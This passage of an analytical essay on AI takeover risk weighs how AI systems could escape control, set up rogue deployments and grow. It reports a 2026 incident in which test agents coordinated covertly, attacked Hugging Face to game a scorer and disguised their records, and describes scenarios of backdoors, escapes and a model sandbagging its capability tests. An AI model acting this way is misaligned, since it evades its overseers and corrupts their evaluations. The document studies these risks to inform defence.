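In Karnofsky's account, even a large number of AI systems would first need an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and build equipment without anyone shutting them down. Otherwise, people who realised what was happening could attack or switch off the few places that hold most of the servers.

He suggests several ways the AI systems could get a headquarters. Human allies who were paid, promised something or threatened could rent land and servers in their own names. The AI systems could also fake their records, so that a company sees a busy and profitable data centre while they use it for themselves. If AI already operates drones and other weapons, they could defend a piece of territory or make a deal with a government. The headquarters would then grow until people hesitated to attack it, as they do with many small countries today.

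Karnofsky expects developers to have spread AI throughout the economy by this time, because it is profitable. His main version therefore resembles part 2 of *What failure looks like*, and several of the routes to a headquarters rely on access that people have already given AI. He says this access isn't strictly necessary, and separately considers a world where people limit human-level AI to a tiny share of the available computers.

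He thinks that world is in many ways more dangerous, and describes it with the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single system that broke out could take over enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit a few people, earn money and rent more machines, with hardly any competition from other AIs. To an outsider, it might look like an investment firm paying for a lot of computing.

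This means restricting access may have a drawback that the earlier arithmetic left out. In the first invented case, where P(S|no A) stayed at 5%, restricting access lowered the total risk from 7.3% to 2.8%. If the restriction also left enough computers idle to make an escaped system more likely to win, the reduction would be smaller. P(S|no A) would have to rise to about 33% to cancel the reduction entirely. Idle hardware alone seems unlikely to cause an increase that large, though nobody has measured the effect.

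The growth from a few copies to millions is the least supported part of the argument. A handful of human-level hackers resembles a criminal gang, and gangs steal money and survive for years without taking over the world. But the copies can use money to make more copies, each as skilled as the first. How fast their number grows depends on how much each copy can earn beyond the cost of its computer while staying hidden from banks and cloud companies. Karnofsky gives no figure for this. He would presumably answer that the growth needn't be fast, but a longer period in hiding gives defenders more chances to notice the copies.

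A second gap is how the AI systems would organise themselves. A manager who suddenly received a million new employees would need months to decide who should do what. Karnofsky mostly assumes coordination, and his 2022 remark that AI systems could open email accounts and write to one another was a guess at the time.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI and two outside research firms published reports on the break-in on the same day in August, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The fullest outside account of how the agents behaved is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research.

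On 8 July, OpenAI started a set of experiments that tested the hacking skill of tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents that received one often looked for a way to cheat. They found a place to leave messages for other agents. More than 50 agents had joined this message board within hours, and about 1,200 had used it by 13 July, posting over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, although they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

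They only wanted the automated scorer to pass them, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

The incident gives Karnofsky's assumption about coordination much better support than it had before. Nobody had designed a management structure for the agents, but one became an organiser and, during its active periods, handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work traceable to it. Agents passed findings to later ones, agreed on signals for stopping or vetoing a piece of work, and ran experiments that risked failing their own task so the group could learn. Together they reached milestones that METR thinks none could have reached alone.

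The incident also supports the sceptics. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. They didn't submit it, because they had read the research paper on the test and believed that the scorer would check how they got the answer. Hundreds of them attacked a company to get round this check. As far as METR understands, OpenAI never built it, so the agents could already have passed. This is a small, clear example of the problem of unwritten knowledge, because the organisation's procedure differed from the published one and an agent could find that out only by risking its own result.

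However, the agents attacked because of their false belief, whereas the sceptical argument often assumes that a plan based on a wrong picture of the world will collapse early. Bad information may make a misaligned system less likely to take over but more likely to do serious damage in the attempt.

The agents also tried to disguise their own records, again to fool the scorer. METR found that they had succeeded in parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. The agents didn't stay hidden from people. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and outside investigators were at OpenAI's offices by the evening of 29 July.

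The case is less clear as evidence about confinement. These agents were at level 1 on the scale of access, and OpenAI hadn't released the internal model that some of them ran on, yet they still reached an outside company. But OpenAI's test environment had connections that the agents could misuse, and they were able to reach much more than they were allowed to. A commenter on Cotra's account of the incident asked what had stopped OpenAI from using a machine with no connection to the internet or to other machines. The break-in shows that developers may fail to confine a model when they intend to, but not that a model can get out of a machine that really is isolated.

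The researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and concentrated on a single week of events. They lacked a small part of the relevant communication, and had so much text to read that they relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although METR says it noted any omission important to the conclusions. The investigation did not cover a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which might reveal more than the attack on Hugging Face does about whether agents can gain a lasting foothold inside their developer.

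### Whether this is halfway to a takeover

Cotra draws a much more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She was one of the METR investigators and had expected to find a few agents that broke out separately to steal answers. She writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, which usually involved a single agent editing a test.

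The route Cotra has in mind begins inside the AI company, where agents would set up a rogue deployment, meaning copies that run on the company's computers without its knowledge or control. They would weaken the systems meant to detect them, bring newer and more capable models into the group, and try to give those models the same loyalties. Meanwhile, the company would hand more of its work to AI. Eventually the rogue group would control the company and the development of its future models, and governments and armies might depend on those models completely. At the end of August 2026, Cotra thought that frontier agents would probably be *able* to set up a rogue deployment within six months.

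Readers of her post questioned the estimate. One listed possible ways to seize power, including new weapons and a sudden robot coup, and thought that most of them wouldn't be available in six months. Another pointed out that her six months applied only to the rogue deployment. "More than 50% of the way" also describes distance and doesn't directly give a probability, since an AI may be halfway to seizing power and still have almost no chance of succeeding.

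Cotra's route also depends on other people's decisions. The company has to keep supplying computers and delegating work, and governments have to adopt the models. They would be granting access, though without knowing about the rogue group. Her scenario is therefore closer to the staged order than to Bostrom's, and someone could accept all of it and still think that a system nobody trusted would fail.

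Another commenter doubted that "rogue agency" described the agents' behavior, since they might just have been trying very hard to finish their task. The distinction matters for predicting a takeover because an agent that only wants to pass a test has no reason to spend two years building a front company. Cotra agrees that these agents made little effort to be sneaky or to plan far ahead, but she thinks they easily could have if they had been trying to fool human investigators. They showed the technical skill to disguise their records. But nobody has seen them keep up a deception for months against people who were looking for it, which requires patience and an accurate idea of what the investigators know.

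### Which part of the estimate moves

A takeover without granted access has to go through several stages. The system must get out, survive while people search for it, acquire enough resources, and then defeat whoever resists. If each probability takes the earlier stages as given, then

P(S|no A) = P(gets out) × P(survives) × P(grows) × P(wins)

The product can't be larger than its smallest term. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the terms are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, which gives a product of about 0.5%. If someone raises the first term to 0.9 because of the Hugging Face incident, the product triples, but only to about 1.6%.

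In practice the terms aren't independent. A system good enough to escape through a hole its developer missed is probably also better than average at hiding, so learning that one has escaped should also raise the estimate for the next stage. The July agents give some reason to raise the third term, because they showed that many copies can organise themselves. They give less reason to raise the second, since investigators were reading their messages within weeks, and hardly any to raise the fourth. Kokotajlo's forecasting record gives a small reason for caution about the fourth. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls his 2021 technical predictions eerily accurate, but says his predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he conceded. A planner that has to anticipate how armies, markets and voters will react faces the harder task of predicting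 social effects.

The sceptics have the better case when a lone model is in a properly isolated test. The model has few chances to try anything and no way to correct its picture of the outside world, and an operator can end the test. The sceptics' case is much weaker when a company runs thousands or millions of copies for months, lets them read its email and write its code, and asks them to check one another's work. Those copies can learn the unwritten rules of at least one institution, their developer, and practise on it.

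If a system stayed outside its developer's control for several months, paid for its own computers and kept working while defenders searched for it, that would be strong evidence against the sceptics, even if it did no damage. Repeated escapes that defenders stopped within days would support the sceptics, particularly if each escaped model was more capable than the last and still did no better.

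## Whether dangerous systems are given wide access

Nobody has yet knowingly had to decide whether to give wide access to an AI system that could take over, so there is no track record for estimating P(A|D), the chance that people would do it. The closest evidence comes from tabletop exercises and from decisions AI companies made in 2026 about their strongest models. In the exercises, people play the ministers and executives who would decide, but they lose nothing if they get it wrong. The companies' decisions were real and expensive, but nobody has shown that any of those models could have defeated a determined human response.

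### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project has built a role-playing version of *AI 2027* that other people can host. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance announced one session, *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, in which the scenario begins in January 2028. A leading American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee, codes as well as the company's best engineers, and matches human experts at a growing range of other tasks. The AI is at roughly level 2 on the scale of access.

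Participants play the American government, the company's leaders, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AI systems. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when the outcome of a contested action is uncertain. Each turn lasts about half an hour and covers one to three months of the scenario, so a session of three or four hours has time for six to eight turns.

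In *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI at a table of about a dozen people. A dice roll determined his character, which wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity. It became more capable at the pace set out in *AI 2027*. Adler notes that a real superintelligence would probably have made better plans than he did.

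The organisers set the pace of AI progress and dice determine the AI's values, so a session can't show that dangerous AI is likely or that it will arrive soon. The players decide what to do with the AI once they have it.

In one recent game, which resembled Plan A, the American government was much more worried and competent than the players expect it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In another recent game, China had the worried and competent government, everyone else behaved as the players thought they really would, and the AI systems won easily.

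The first result follows fairly directly from the role the organisers gave the American government. The second is more informative, because China's player wanted to prevent a takeover and couldn't. China had less computing power and less international influence than the United States, and it had nothing to offer the American government and company, which weren't afraid of a takeover. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, so another player might have done better.

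The AI in that second game sought power but respected some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly looked for outrageous behaviour that this AI would have avoided anyway. Past a certain level of capability, everyone of strategic importance needed AI advisers, and the AI systems used conflicts between people to advance their own goals. Nobody had to make one large decision to trust them, since a leader whose rivals all have excellent advice has good reason to want it too, even with some doubts about its source.

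The game may exaggerate how well AI persuasion works. "Reality" has to decide whether an argument succeeds, and a player in both games wasn't sure that real AI would be as persuasive as it was in play.

General release made surprisingly little difference to the outcome. In one phase, the strongest model was not public, and a single AI with nearly half the world's computing power was far ahead of the rest. In another, the public had frontier AI too, but the five largest groups of AI systems still controlled roughly 90% of the computing power, money and contact with powerful people. Level 4 access for everyone therefore does not mean that everyone's AI can check the developer's.

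In another session, the leading Western AI was on the humans' side but deliberately underperformed whenever its owners tested its capabilities. The other Western players were horrified and assumed it was misaligned. Its player explained only after the game that the AI had been trying to smooth the transition to a world with such AI. Players can evidently misjudge friendly systems as well as hostile ones. To keep P(A|D) low, people must be able to distinguish friendly systems from hostile ones or be willing to do without both.

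### Intelligence Rising

An older game, *Intelligence Rising*, puts more emphasis on the race between developers. According to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities designed it to let decision-makers test their assumptions about the gradual development of AI. It now has five versions, including an online role-play and an educational board game, and takes four to twelve players.

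Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a typical game with four teams, which represent governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. No team represents AI. The teams develop AI during the game, so a dangerous system would have whatever access its makers had chosen to give it.

Axios reports that competition tends to drive the game's players to adopt AI recklessly. The facilitators drew their lessons from 43 games and almost 200 hours of play over four years. But the organisers chose the rivals, and a team that represents OpenAI against DeepSeek has a reason to hurry from the start. The players still decide how much danger to accept in return for speed, and they could try to negotiate instead. Their recklessness is some evidence that people who understand the risk in principle will take it anyway when they fear that somebody else is about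 to win.

### RAND's exercises start the day after

RAND, an American research organisation, begins its Day After AGI exercises later in the story. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". The participants play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, a cabinet-level group that advises the President. A simulated National Security Advisor guides the meeting, and the players discuss options that their staffs present, then recommend a response.

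The crisis is already acute by the time the committee meets. If somebody gave an AI too much access, they did so before the game began, so the players can no longer refuse it. These exercises are therefore better at testing whether a government could recover from a bad decision than whether it would make one.

"Cyber Surprise" shows the difference. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a commentary on RAND's report, describes six sessions with RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior security officials. In the game, China has developed LING MAO, an AI that finds and repairs flaws in software. It is already in use at the start, and its repairs are cutting off American spies' long-standing access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, manufacturers and telephone companies, while others disrupt Taiwan just before a typhoon.

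The players couldn't tell whether China had ordered the attacks, an AI had escaped its operators' control, or someone else was exploiting the confusion. They also knew little about how capable LING MAO was, or even how advanced comparable American models were. Many still wanted to sabotage LING MAO, or to use their remaining access to Chinese networks before they lost it. Some raised the possibility of an intelligence operation to obtain the model.

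The idea of stealing the AI is worrying if the AI might be out of control, because a successful theft would bring a copy of it to the United States. The American government would then have the same fear of falling behind, along with a powerful new tool it didn't understand.

Two reports in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series also combine results from many more sessions. The report on loss of control draws on 26 games with five scenarios, played between June 2025 and February 2026. The report on economic disruption covers 26 games that usually lasted two hours and had 10 to 16 players. Both include a scenario about business and civil society, so the totals may overlap and can't safely be added.

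The economic games come closer to the question of granting access. Their players saw that faster adoption of AI might help the United States keep pace with China but make the country less stable, while with slower adoption it could lose economic and geopolitical ground. They found no easy answer, and they didn't trust the companies to inform them. One recommendation is that governments learn to evaluate frontier systems themselves instead of relying on what AI developers report.

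RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes another game, in which national leaders must decide how to develop AGI and bring it into their societies while facing economic, military and cultural pressures.

Players in these exercises know that the session is about AI causing trouble, so they may be more suspicious than real ministers trying a new assistant would be. Short turns and the wish for an eventful game have the opposite effect. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so the results are not a sound basis for putting a percentage on P(A|D). The exercises are more useful for showing why players say they grant access. Players mostly cite fear of a rival and the need for good advice, and neither reason requires them to believe that the AI is safe.

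### Five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published five written scenarios in *The future of AI*, each with two endings. The scenarios vary in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is.

The speed of AI adoption also varies across CFG's scenarios, but as an outcome of other factors. CFG considered making "quick AI uptake", defined as more than a billion weekly users, a basic variable. It decided against this because the number of users depends on what the systems can do, who develops them, how well the safeguards work and how fierce the competition is. In an arms race, for example, CFG expects developers to delay commercial products.

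| Scenario | Where the strongest AI first does much of its work | How its access widens | Nearest order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | In ordinary products | A company publishes a capable model, and outsiders remove its safeguards | None, since people cause the harm |
| Big AI | In products and inside the big AI companies | Consumers and firms come to depend on a few suppliers | Access-first, without a takeover |
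| Diplomacy | Inside the developer | A government body approves release to the public | Staged, with an escape |
| Arms race | In intelligence agencies and secret government projects | Armed forces automate more of their command systems | Staged access, but no hostile AI |
| Take-off | Inside the developer | A President asks for its release | Staged |

In "Diplomacy", FrontierAI's model, Nova, secretly puts several backdoors into critical systems while helping the company's engineers improve their security. Around New Year 2027, the company shares its latest model with a government testing centre, whose staff ask for more time. The centre gives conditional approval in September, and soon millions of people are using Nova.

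One of those users keeps telling Nova to make fast profits from cryptocurrency. Each session starts a new copy with no memory of earlier ones, but this user's copy rediscovers a backdoor and uses it to escape. The escaped copies make about $140,000, mostly by phishing and draining digital wallets, before FrontierAI and the authorities shut them down. The escape depended on both the dangerous work Nova began at level 2 and the opportunity to exploit it at level 4.

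The public reacts strongly, and the United States and China eventually agree to stop companies from releasing more capable models. But neither government wants to fall behind, so both let the companies keep developing them internally. The agreement would do a lot to protect against terrorists using a chatbot, but much less against a developer's own system.

In "Take-off", FrontierAI keeps Pantheon, a group of AI systems that work together almost as one mind, for its own research. The President worries about how much power this gives the company and asks it to release Pantheon to the public. The chief executive resists until Pantheon persuades him. By 2030, AI systems are running whole organisations. The people nominally in charge often overruled the systems a year earlier, but now they approve what the systems recommend. In the darker ending, most of the advanced systems turn out to have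 been misaligned all along and waiting for control of important infrastructure.

A government could follow the President's reasoning without being greedy or foolish. Secret AI gives its owners an advantage over everyone else, and general release reduces that advantage. But if the system is hostile, release also gives it access to everyone else's business. A regulator worried only about powerful companies and one worried only about misaligned AI would therefore give the President opposite advice.

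In the "Arms race" scenario, China steals the weights of several American models but doesn't use them directly in its military operations, because it fears that somebody has poisoned their training data. It does use them to speed up the training of its own next models, so the stolen models still contribute to the systems its military will get later.

These five stories shouldn't be treated as independent evidence for the staged order. CFG combined nine yes-or-no variables, discarded combinations that seemed implausible or less relevant to policy, and deliberately gave no probabilities. It also left out futures in which powerful open models do no large-scale harm, though it said such futures aren't unlikely. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the experts CFG consulted, so its agreement with *AI 2027* about secret internal models may reflect shared reasoning more than independent conclusions.

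### What AI companies did in 2026

Several companies have since faced milder versions of these choices. Anthropic at first offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. METR evaluated an early version in March 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic published a joint system card describing the abilities and risks of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. If Fable 5 was the first model of that class available to the public, the delay was at least ten weeks, and probably longer, since Anthropic's own staff had presumably been using the model before METR evaluated it.

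OpenAI said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra, which it hadn't yet released. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, the company confirmed that the model had reached that level, the highest in its safety framework. On 3 September, it began giving Astra to a limited set of organisations and said paying ChatGPT customers would get it over the following days. OpenAI was therefore working on Astra internally at least 27 days before the first stage of release.

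The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full abilities. This restriction helps against criminals who want Astra's help, but less against a model with its own aims, because the model still has the ability and the restriction mainly limits what customers can ask for.

OpenAI also slowed its training. In August, it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It began a broader pause in September, when one of its agents got round a restriction on internet access. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI said the pause also covered evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with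 tools.

As worded, the September pause is unusual because it covers tool use, which also limits what the model can do inside the company. A company that only delays a release can keep using the model for research. Most of the other restrictions of 2026 affected levels 3 and 4, but this one reached level 2, where *AI 2027* and Cotra's story both place the danger.

A few days later, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests. Of all the decisions that year, this is the closest to the one in P(A|D), because OpenAI was deciding whether to release a strong model after seeing evidence that it disregarded instructions.

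### Weak models everywhere, strong ones indoors

Ordinary use of AI kept growing. ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, more than the threshold CFG had set for quick uptake of AI as a whole. In July, 22% of American firms were using AI, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis put the figure at 18% eight months earlier on the same Census question.

Change was faster inside Anthropic, which estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so outsiders have good reason to be cautious about the exact number.

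The figures for weekly users and firms don't show how many AI systems can move money or change software without a person's approval. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe counts as a weekly user, and a firm can count as using AI if one department has it draft letters. The 26% figure describes work in which the AI has much more responsibility, but only at one AI company.

Together with the release dates, though, the figures suggest that weaker models have spread very widely, while the strongest go first to the developer's own staff, then to selected customers, and some weeks or months later to the public, sometimes without all their functions. *AI 2027* describes a similar gap between internal and public AI, but the real gaps with known dates are shorter than the scenario's roughly nine months between Agent-4 turning hostile and the public release of Agent-5.

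Companies don't always keep their best model to themselves. Astra was on its way to customers within a month of OpenAI's August warning, and developers need revenue to pay for computers. The delay may reflect ordinary testing and a shortage of chips as much as caution. If a model becomes dangerous only after several months of use and further training, even a short delay before release could put the change at level 4.

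### How a new model inherits the old one's access

The pattern also explains why people can disagree about whether access or capability came first in the same history. Suppose a bank connects an AI assistant to its payment system in January. The assistant prepares transfers and a clerk approves them. By April, the clerk has found no mistakes for weeks, so the bank lets the assistant send small payments by itself. In May, the developer finishes a much stronger model and uses it internally. In July, the developer switches the assistant to the stronger model.

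A single date for "deployment" hides the difference between when the product got access to the bank's money and when the model did. The product's access dates to January or April, before the dangerous model existed, which gives the access-first order. If deployment means the model's own access, the date is July, two months after the model became dangerous inside the developer, and the order is staged.

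The relevant date for the formula is July, when the dangerous model itself gets access. The events of January and April explain why A was so easy. The bank's managers judged an older model when they decided to trust the assistant, and possibly nobody there made a new decision when the model was replaced. If a thousand banks had each decided to trust the old model, the developer's single decision to replace it would give the new model access at all of them.

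A successor can inherit its predecessor's connections, accounts and permissions, such as permission to make payments below a set limit without a person's approval. It can also inherit users' habit of trusting its predecessor, and security holes, such as backdoors, that an earlier system left behind. In CFG's "Diplomacy", a new copy of Nova doesn't remember the backdoors but can still find and use them.

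Staff habits may be the hardest thing to reset when an AI system is updated. A company can cancel every password that day, but a clerk who has stopped checking small transfers probably won't start again because the version number has changed. In "Take-off", people learn over about a year that the AI is nearly always right, and afterwards they approve almost everything. They have good reason to trust the systems' competence but much less reason to trust the systems' aims, especially after an update.

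A new model doesn't always inherit its predecessor's access automatically. A careful customer may stay on a fixed version and test the next one before switching. A hospital might require the new model to earn each permission again, starting with tasks that a doctor checks. A developer can also withhold part of that access. Astra moved into ChatGPT, which has an enormous number of users, but the public version couldn't use its full hacking abilities for them.

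A rule that resets permissions whenever the model changes would take up customers' time and annoy those who rely on the product. It would also turn a developer's single decision back into many decisions, some of which would differ from the developer's. The main difficulty is that developers sometimes update models in small steps. If the bank's permissions lapse only after a "major" change, someone has to decide what counts as major, and in *AI 2027* even Agent-4 begins as a copy of its predecessor.

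### Whether the staged order fits

The events of 2026 support the timing that the staged order requires. Developers have stronger models than the public for a while, let them do important work, and usually release them. By each new release, there are also more accounts, more connected software and more people used to asking an AI.

The delays are evidence of how companies treat powerful models, but the formula concerns how they would treat models that are both powerful and misaligned. Astra may be dangerous in a criminal's hands without being hostile itself, so the events don't show whether a developer would release a model that was secretly planning a takeover.

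The same events can be read the opposite way. If companies in a race can hold back voluntarily, then access is a choice, and P(A|D) could be quite low. OpenAI gave up a planned release despite strong commercial reasons to go ahead, and it paused work that its researchers wanted to do. Anthropic restricted a model that the public would presumably have paid for. The exercises offer some support for this reading, since the humans won easily in the game where they managed to pause.

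This reading is right that competition does not make every release inevitable. In *AI 2027*, a committee votes to continue despite evidence of hostility, whereas OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on less alarming evidence. But OpenAI could leave GPT-6 Astra on the market while it worked on the successor, and the committee believed it had no such fallback. A company would find it harder to stop if its whole research programme depended on the suspect model and a competitor was about to overtake it.

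How well the restraint of 2026 would carry over also depends on whether the developer catches the problem. The chance of wide access splits accordingly:

P(A|D) = P(caught) × P(A|caught) + P(not caught) × P(A|not caught)

where every term takes D as given. Suppose developers catch half of all dangerous systems before wide release. They give wide access to 20% of the ones they catch, perhaps after a hasty repair, and to 95% of the ones they miss. P(A|D) is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95, or 57.5%. If the companies became so strict that they never released a system they had caught, the figure would fall only to 47.5%. If they stayed as they were but caught 80% of dangerous systems, it would fall to 35%.

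These figures are made up, and stricter companies would make more difference if P(A|caught) were much higher. But the figures show how the two readings can both be partly right. GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that P(A|caught) is lower than *AI 2027* assumes. It provides almost no evidence about P(A|not caught), because a system whose aims nobody has discovered looks like any other good product, and the public doesn't find out that a company released a dangerous model by mistake until the model does something.

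Even P(A|caught) is based on very few cases, and a company may later release a model it shelved. OpenAI might find out why GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its limits, or it might train the model until the tests stop showing the behaviour. The two would look much the same from outside at first. Christiano's patched factories and Cotra's Alex both illustrate why either one could produce a better test score. Withholding a model therefore lowers P(A|D) permanently only if the company has a sound way to decide when to release it.

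A developer that keeps a model to itself prevents customers from giving it dangerous permissions, but also from reporting odd behaviour that could reveal a problem. In the "Unstable pause" ending of CFG's "Diplomacy", the ban on releasing strong models forces foreign safety institutes and university laboratories to test their methods on older systems, which may not be sophisticated enough to hide anything. Some safety experts in the story want to give the weights to a few trusted outside scientists, but the American and Chinese governments hesitate because the models could reveal military capabilities to their rivals.
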